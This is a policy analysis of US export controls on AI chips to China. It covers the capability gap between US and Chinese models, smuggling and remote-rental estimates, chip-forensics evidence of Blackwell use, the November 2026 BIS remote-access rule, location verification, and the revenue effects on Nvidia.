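In July 2026 the gap between Chinese and American models seemed to have nearly closed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

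Government testers found K3 much weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It took full control of the target in none of 41 software-exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. These were preliminary tests in one field, but they suggest that K3 was closer to the frontier in coding than in hacking.

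By late November the gap was clear again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the gap arose because the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The new rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, too late to have slowed the training of a model already on sale. Faster American progress is the more likely cause.

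All these comparisons cover only released models, so they probably understate the American lead. The leading American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. If they hold models back for three months longer than Chinese labs do, the real lag is three months longer than the public one.

### Small training runs

The shortage is easier to see in the size of Chinese training runs than in test scores. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations were used to train each model, though its figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are rough.

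| Model | Country | Released | Operations (trillion trillion) | Epoch AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the operations that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 nearly three years earlier, as one would expect from a developer short of chips. But K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4, which came out six months before it and used over 80 times as many operations. GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with far fewer operations, so American labs differ widely too in what they get from a given amount of computing power. Small training runs have held Chinese developers back much less than the size of those runs would suggest, probably partly because the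 developers are more efficient and partly because they learned from American models.

### What Chinese developers say

The most detailed testimony is a leaked transcript of a meeting on 20 May 2026 between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it. Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026) reports that Liang halted the next funding round because he was unhappy with the public discussion of the remarks, which is some evidence that he made them.

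In the transcript, Liang describes computing power, not talent, as the main American advantage. The shortage of computing power affects the quality of DeepSeek's models, the experiments it can run, the products it can develop and its ability to keep its best people.

Liang also estimated that a very large model, with 800 billion parameters active at a time (V3 had 37 billion), would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 chips, 8% of the 200,000. Liang didn't explain his ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip, but it is close to what the specifications imply, since the B200 has four and a half times the TPP of the 950.

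DeepSeek's finances support the claim that chips are scarcer than money. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) reports that the company had just raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. That would pay for nearly 250,000 H200s at $30,000 each, which is more than ten times the stock Liang described.

According to UA.News' *Tencent warns US chip restrictions may delay next AI model*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the new rule on rented chips set everyone in China back and that Tencent's next model would probably take longer. A company gains little by telling its own shareholders that a product will be late, though executives often have a reason to complain about export controls.

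Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and its next flagship could slip to the middle of 2027. The source said capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall.

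Z.ai, another leading developer, has missed a planned November release for its GLM-5.5. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. The Reuters story it draws on, carried by The Business Times, attributes the delay so far partly to American safeguards against copying. It mentions the chip rule only as a possible cause of further delay.

### Training on Huawei chips

Chinese developers could get around the shortage of Nvidia chips if they could train their models on Huawei's. DeepSeek reportedly tried this in 2025 and failed. Its later work to run V4 on Huawei's chips is weak evidence that it can train on them, because adapting a finished model to a chip is much easier than training a model on it. DeepSeek didn't expect Huawei's first training chips until months after V4 came out, so it probably did most of V4's training on Nvidia hardware.

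News outlets have drawn opposite lessons from Liang's remarks. Spider's Web emphasises his admission that Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. OhmyNews, a Korean news site, quotes him as saying that production capacity was the only problem with Chinese chips. It also describes TileLang, a programming language from Peking University that lets developers write a routine once for several makers' chips. DeepSeek used it to cut one important routine from more than 500 lines of code to 80. Software is probably becoming a smaller obstacle, but the shortage of chips remains a large one.

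The best counter-example is LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained entirely on Chinese processors (Fortune, 2026). The model performed about as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February 2026. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can already train a model only months behind the frontier. But a single success doesn't show how many failed runs came before it, how long it took or which chips Meituan used for experiments.

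Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Huawei systems can sustain long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Until several labs have completed such runs, a tighter ban on American chips would hurt Chinese training more than one would expect from Huawei's sales figures.

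### Efficiency and open models

Chinese developers have responded to chip shortages by getting more out of each chip. DeepSeek redesigned attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, so that the model examines only the parts that matter. OhmyNews reports that this made training up to nine times faster, though the figure probably applies to that step on long texts rather than to a whole training run. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek also says its V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor to keep track of a conversation. This eases the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which limits Huawei's output.

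This is real progress, but it doesn't make chips less important, because a lab with ten times as many chips can use the same technique and still do ten times as much. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so American labs can adopt it. V4's cost advantage is also modest. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven sets of tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

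Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the controls may also have encouraged China to build an open AI ecosystem. They compared policy documents, model releases, research papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Around major US policy announcements, programmers made more copies, or "forks", of language-model projects, with a weekly increase of 0.143 per project for those linked to China and 0.012 for those linked to the United States. After the October 2022 rule, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power.

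The difference in forks is small, about one extra copy of each Chinese project every seven or eight weeks. The study shows only that these changes happened around the same time as the controls. New models and the worldwide AI boom also attracted programmers, and China was promoting open-source software before the chip rules. The results fit the idea that scarcity pushes developers towards open, efficient models, but Jin and colleagues don't measure whether scarcity brought those models closer to the American frontier.

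### Other explanations for the lag

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, and several other causes affect the lag.

Chinese labs have kept using chips they bought before each rule took effect, probably including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. In August 2025 Tencent said it had enough chips to train models for several years, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. A ban therefore takes years to have its full effect, and smuggled and rented chips delay it further. The short lags of 2025 and 2026 partly reflect earlier sales.

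Chinese labs have also learned from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot attributes the gains in its K3 model to design changes.

A lab that copies leading models will tend to stay a fairly steady distance behind them, however fast they improve and however few chips the lab has for pretraining. That could explain why the lag didn't grow as the American advantage in computing power did. The Decoder raises the possibility that copying also explains K3's uneven results. American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in the same months that Washington restricted rented chips, so if the lag grows in 2027, both measures will be plausible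 causes. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the defences would have the earlier effect, on post-training, while the chip rule would affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Money and talent also favour the United States. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). According to Qian, Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. These differences would leave Chinese labs behind even with plenty of chips. But they are partly tied to the shortage, because researchers prefer labs where they can run more experiments.

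The controls have probably delayed China's best models by some months, given the size of the training runs and what developers tell their own investors. The measured lag can't show how long the delay was, because much of the lag must have had other causes. It was longest in 2024, when Chinese companies had only recently lost access to the H800.

### A longer lag or fewer users?

When chips are short, companies tend to supply their own models first. Tencent said in 2025 that it was keeping AI chips for itself instead of renting them to customers, which held back its cloud business, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. If that pattern holds, a tighter ban would mainly reduce how widely people in China use AI.

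The pattern has since changed, because Chinese chips now handle much of the inference for users. Tencent expects the November rule to do little harm to its cloud revenue, since its models can run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. It expects the rule to hurt training, for which it still needs Nvidia chips. A ban on a chip such as the H200, which Beijing has wanted companies to use for training, would therefore mostly slow the development of new models, while a ban on the H20, which is better suited to inference, would mostly have reduced the use of models already built.

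Moonshot's estimate suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose China had one leading lab, and each of its models was four months behind the American frontier on release. If the lab released a new model every six months, the lag would grow from four months to ten before each release, and average seven. If it released one a year, the lag would grow to 16 months and average ten. Other labs release models in between, so the national lag would increase by less than three months unless the ban slowed them all.

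The effect also depends on how many chips a single lab can get. Measured by TPP, the 50,000 GB300s in Liang's example equal roughly 115,000 H200s. BIS had approved about 150,000 American chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, enough for each company to do one such run. Those approvals could have made a large difference to China's best model, even though they would have added only modestly to the country's total computing power.

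A ban would do much less to limit the use of Chinese models abroad. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. CAISI tested V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s in the cloud. Tencent plans to run its AI assistant, WorkBuddy, in other companies' data centres outside China.

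## Smuggling and rented computing power abroad

An embargo takes away only the computing power that Chinese companies can't get some other way. If it stops the sale of 100,000 H200s but leads Chinese companies to smuggle or rent the equivalent of 30,000 more than they otherwise would, the net reduction is 70,000. This calculation leaves out the Blackwells that Chinese companies would smuggle or rent under either policy, because the January 2026 rule also bars their sale to China.

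On recent figures, even a small increase in smuggling under an embargo could matter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. Nvidia delivered only about 80,000 H200s in 2026, so an embargo that raised smuggling by a sixth would not have reduced China's chip supply. If China had received all 890,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS thought the rule allowed, smuggling would have had to nearly triple to make up for the lost sales.

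A stricter ban does raise the reward for evasion. An eight-chip H200 server sold for about $900,000 in mainland China in October 2026, when its chips would have cost about $240,000 from Nvidia. (Beijing's own restrictions on imports are partly responsible for that gap.)

The H20 ban of April to July 2025 is the closest thing to a test of whether smuggling can replace legal sales. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of banned chips reached China in those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had averaged roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, so smugglers brought in almost as much arithmetic speed as the ban had removed, but only about a tenth of the memory bandwidth. Many of the smuggled chips were also Blackwells that people would have smuggled even without the ban.

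Legal sales also make illegal chips harder to identify. If no Chinese company could lawfully own an H200, finding one in a Chinese data centre would be evidence of a violation. Once Nvidia has sold 80,000 of them there, an investigator needs serial numbers and sales records to tell the legal chips from the illegal ones. This problem doesn't apply to Blackwells. An embargo now couldn't eliminate it for older chips, because Chinese companies already lawfully own H800s, H20s and H200s.

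### How many chips smugglers have moved

Most known smuggling involves intermediaries outside China, who buy chips through ordinary sales channels and send them to China. Resellers there then find buyers, which is legal under Chinese law. Researchers can therefore estimate the total by counting either chips that went missing abroad or chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first started with alleged diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. The second, based on resale, multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000.

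| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The similar totals are weaker confirmation than they look, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale method from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher in H100-equivalents mainly because Epoch AI assumed that more of the chips were Blackwells.

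The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The evidence for the resale estimate is also patchy. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but warned that the data were probably unreliable.

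Two unproven cases make up about 90% of the diversions on Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers.

US and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia staff inspected them, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*.

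Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

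Malaysia now requires permits to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October. If each server held eight chips, the two seizures total about 800 chips, or about 0.3% of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025.

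### Rented chips

Chinese companies have had less need to smuggle chips because they could rent computing power. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) described these rentals in May as perfectly legal, even from data centres inside the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home.

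King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts Chinese rentals worldwide at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The higher number is a limit on what was available, not an estimate of Chinese use. King calculated it by taking the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity set aside for American AI labs. The lower number comes from press reports of actual deals. King thinks it is probably about right, and it is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million.

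Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia, but the amount is harder to establish. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Tan describes another 2,300 in Indonesia that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rents. Together, these chips equal about 87,000 H100s in computing power, which is a minimum for the region.

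Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. If half were Blackwells, they would equal about 450,000 H100s. That is a rough maximum for what Chinese companies rented in Malaysia, since they can't have rented all of them. A few hundred thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable guess for the whole region. The figure was due to grow, since Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity, which they have reserved on contracts of five to seven years.

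Tan gives several reasons for not having restricted rentals. American intelligence agencies might learn about Chinese AI from cloud providers, though the providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work. Washington could also cut off rentals quickly in a crisis, but only once. China might retaliate against restrictions, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earths after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

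He also doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter, arguing that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could adjust a frontier model but are far too few to train one. This understates the risk, because those chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks. V3 is two years old, but newer Chinese models may not have needed many more chips than INF Tech has.

### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

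On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published evidence that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips. He found it in the weights of their open models. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes the method in detail.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting values generated from a single number, called the seed. It divides this work among the chip's processing units, and the number of units affects where each value ends up. In DePue's simplified example, one of 48 units fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while one of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

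Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units and the B200 and B300 have 148. The GB200 and GB300, which are Blackwells paired with an Nvidia general-purpose processor, have 152. The arrangement of the starting values can therefore identify the type of chip. Training overwrites most of these values but leaves a few intact, such as those reserved for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

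DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout to find those that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested each match on other values from the same model that he had kept out of the search. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell:

- DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the B200 or B300.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the GB200 or GB300.

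He also ran the software on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash, while a Hopper H100 couldn't reproduce them. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 of the rows he tested from Kimi K3. When he applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express.

The evidence that a Blackwell chip created V4-Flash's starting values is very strong. DePue ruled out an AMD chip for that model because Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. For the other five models, an AMD chip with about half of its processing units switched off could have left the same pattern, though a lab would have little reason to set up a whole cluster that way.

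A lab could create the starting values on one kind of chip and train on another, so it is only an inference that Blackwells also did the training. The inference is natural because a lab would normally start a run on the chips it meant to use. The six models aren't six separate training runs, as Moonshot developed K3.1-Pro from K3. The method works only on open-weight models that still contain some of their starting values. DePue found no such pattern in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

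Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November. It also reports that the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese developers still matched Hopper.

The weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them, so the study can't distinguish smuggling from renting. Other evidence suggests both happened. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used others in Thailand.

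DePue estimates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, and that V4-Pro and K3 each needed thousands for two to three months. These are rough guesses, and his wider range for V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500. If 3,000 Blackwells can train a flagship model, the run uses only about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Controls that stopped nine-tenths of smuggling would greatly reduce China's total computing power but could still leave its best labs with enough chips for a training run of that size.

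Legal sales also complicate enforcement. The method can't distinguish the H800, H100 and H200 because all three leave the same pattern, so a model trained on smuggled H100s would look the same as one trained on licensed H200s.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS restricted renting computing power a week after the study came out. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the rule took effect on 19 November and that BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The rule has two main parts for data centres.

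A new licence requirement applies to advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where the exemption covers only transactions among companies that the US government has approved in advance.

The second part is the worldwide licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. The faster the chip, the fewer it takes to reach that limit:

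- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 chips
- Rubin: 12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 = about 86 chips, little more than one of Nvidia's 72-chip systems

A cluster of 760 H200s would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek V3's final run. The known rentals are all far above the limit:

| Renter and location | Chips | TPP, counting each chip as a B200 | Multiple of the limit |
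|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The limit applies to each data centre, not to each customer. Two Chinese companies renting 400 H200s each in the same building would together exceed it. Data centres that operate as a single pool count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. These chips would be useful for experiments and for serving users, but not for one large training run, because the chips in such a run must constantly exchange results.

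The rule requires exporters to find out whether Chinese companies own or control any of a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of any such ownership or control. One exemption covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees. Companies that rely on it must file a report with BIS.

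Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". The threat gives BIS strong leverage over a provider that wants Rubin chips next year, but less over one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS also says that its older rules covered some rentals, including those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that read the rules more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster says BIS's claims about past rentals are open to dispute. If BIS is right, some of the deals that Tan called legal were violations.

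The remaining gap is in the United States, where the rule doesn't seem to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power, because selling chips to an American data centre isn't an export. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by treating the rental itself as an export.

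### Checking where a chip is

Location verification uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies using a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

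A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that the network is slow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 400 H200s. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell.

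The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of location verification on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and congressional leaders have since agreed to put it in the defence bill.

This method only works when a chip is running and connected, so it can't locate one in transit or in a warehouse. Determined smugglers can also interfere with the signals. And it does nothing about renting, because a Blackwell chip in Malaysia that a Chinese lab uses over a network is still in its declared location.

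Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that officials could introduce within about a year. They judge three highly effective at detecting violations: delay-based location checks, visits to data centres and random return requests. These ratings are based on the two researchers' judgement, not on tests. Visits are expensive, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors.

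With random return requests, officials pick chips by serial number and give the owner a day or two to hand them in at a nearby American embassy or trade office. The method works well because a small sample is enough. If a fraction p of an owner's chips is missing and officials ask for n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were missing, 30 requests would reveal this 96% of the time. Officials would first need a register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS doesn't have.

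For rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing power each customer receives, using the provider's billing and usage records. They rate these audits only moderately effective, partly because a customer can spread its work across several providers. BIS would struggle to do any of this alone. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would not be enough, so they favour giving much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors.

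### Which limit is easiest to enforce?

A compute ratio cap is the hardest to enforce, because smuggling and renting make China's total even harder to estimate. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips alone differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the 890,000 that CNAS thought the January rule would allow. A cap on licensed sales, like the 50% limit in that rule, is much easier to enforce because officials only need to count what exporters ship.

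A threshold is easy to apply to legal sales because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed. An embargo is simpler still because officials don't have to judge which Chinese buyers to trust. But under either policy, the difficult part of enforcement is tracking chips that exporters have lawfully sold to other countries, since both policies ban Blackwells, the most valuable chips to smuggle.

An embargo would add the H200 to the chips officials have to track and would make it more valuable in China. A threshold is therefore slightly easier to enforce, but only if Chinese companies can buy the chips it allows. While Beijing keeps most H200s out, those companies have nearly as much reason to smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad under a threshold as under an embargo. For now, close checks on data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours would reduce leakage more than switching policies would.

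## What restrictions cost US chipmakers

Smuggled and rented chips still earn Nvidia money, because somebody bought them from it first. Chips that Chinese companies would have bought openly and now do without are lost sales. Critics of the restrictions argue that such losses will eventually weaken the American lead they are meant to protect. That could happen in four ways:

- Chipmakers earn less in China and spend less on research.
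- Chinese developers move to Huawei's software, and developers elsewhere follow.
- Huawei takes customers from Nvidia in third countries.
- Foreign customers and suppliers avoid American parts, because Washington might cut them off.

### Nvidia's revenue from China

RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) cites analysts' estimates that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before October 2022. Nvidia doesn't publish the exact share. In 2026 the share was at most a tenth of that estimate.

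| Period | Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China | Share of its data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Not published | 20–25% |
| May to July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2.2% |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | None in Nvidia's forecast | 0% |

The May to July figure comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August. At $30,000 a chip, it would add fewer than 30,000 H200s to the roughly 80,000 Nvidia delivered in the following quarter. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion from all its markets for the quarter to January.

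The largest single loss came from a sudden change in the rules. When Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia had a stock of chips designed for China and contracts to buy parts for more. It first estimated the cost at $5.5 billion, then recorded a $4.5 billion charge. Chips designed to fit under a threshold are hard to sell elsewhere, so a chipmaker can lose more money when officials keep moving the threshold than when they leave it alone.

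An opinion article on Fox News puts American chipmakers' losses much higher, at $50 billion a year in sales and $35 billion in profit. Nvidia and AMD couldn't have earned that much in 2026, because Beijing was keeping most H200s out and parts were scarce.

### From lost sales to lost research

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses a simple model to estimate how losing sales in China would affect research spending. American companies sold $77 billion of chips in China in 2024, and the industry spends 17.7% of its revenue on research and development. At that rate, losing all of those sales would cut research spending by about $14 billion a year, from a total of $56 billion. ITIF also estimates that the industry would support 80,000 fewer jobs and that, after five years, American companies would have 38% of world chip sales instead of 48%.

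The $77 billion covers all chips, including those for phones and cars, so a full embargo on data-centre AI chips would not affect most of those sales. Applying the same percentage to the $2.4 billion from Nvidia's best recent quarter in China gives about $425 million of research spending.

ITIF assumes that companies cut research in line with sales, and calls this conservative because research usually falls faster. This assumption fits Nvidia poorly because the company earns far more than it spends on research. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the three months to October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Reports 103 Percent Revenue Surge for Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is about three times what it had expected to spend on all operating expenses, including research. Even in the fiscal year of the H20 charge, it returned $41.1 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26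 CFO Commentary*. If Nvidia loses a few billion dollars of Chinese sales, it will probably reduce share buybacks before it cancels a chip.

Research spending across the industry has risen since the controls began. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compares 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 rule, sorting them by what their managers had told investors about its effects. Affected companies raised their research spending by 68%, and the others by 27%.

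This doesn't mean the controls helped. They applied to the part of the industry that was about to boom, as Schumacher acknowledges, so the affected companies would have grown quickly anyway. He also took his 30 companies from a stock index as it stood in September 2024, and any that the controls had badly damaged might have dropped out by then. But a rise of 68% would be surprising if lost Chinese sales had seriously hurt research.

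### What changes if demand falls

Losing a customer costs a company little when another is waiting for the same product. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double in the fiscal year to January 2028. Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70% because it couldn't get enough parts. Its revenue this fiscal year should exceed $400 billion, so the demand it can't meet comes to more than $120 billion. CNAS thought Nvidia could sell China 850,000 H200s under the January rule, which would have brought in about $25 billion at $30,000 each.

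Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to 75% and made commitments that assume demand will last. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, $203 billion of it in the next fiscal year. Nvidia could also owe up to $118 billion under guarantees it has given for other companies. Kress expected AI labs that rely on Nvidia's financial backing to provide about a quarter of its business next year.

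If those labs cut their orders, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't use, as it did with the H20 but on a far larger scale. Every chip it could sell to China would then be an extra sale, and a ban would cost it all the profit on those chips.

Even if a slump coincided with a ban, Nvidia could afford its research for some time. Its net income in the three months to October was $65 billion, about seven times its expected operating expenses. AMD earns much less, so the combination would threaten its research sooner.

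### Chips that Americans could have bought

When parts are scarce, making chips for China can also leave fewer for American buyers, as IFP assumed in some of its export scenarios. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM and a B200 needs eight, so the memory in four H200s could supply three B200s. Those three B200s would have 1.7 times the combined computing power of the four H200s.

Nvidia shipped too few H200s to China for the memory they used to matter much. The memory in those 80,000 chips would have supplied 60,000 B200s, or 3% of the 2 million Nvidia chips that Amazon plans to add by mid-2028. If Nvidia had made another 850,000 H200s for China, their memory would have been enough for about 640,000 B200s, nearly a third of the number Amazon plans to add.

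Nvidia denies a trade-off, saying in September 2025 that H20 sales had no effect on its supply of other chips. That was plausible because it already had a large stock of H20s, but it is less plausible for H200s newly made in 2026, when Nvidia describes memory prices as extreme.

Eastland reports that when Jensen Huang told senators the best chips should go to American companies, Senator Jim Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act, which would give those companies priority. Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill.

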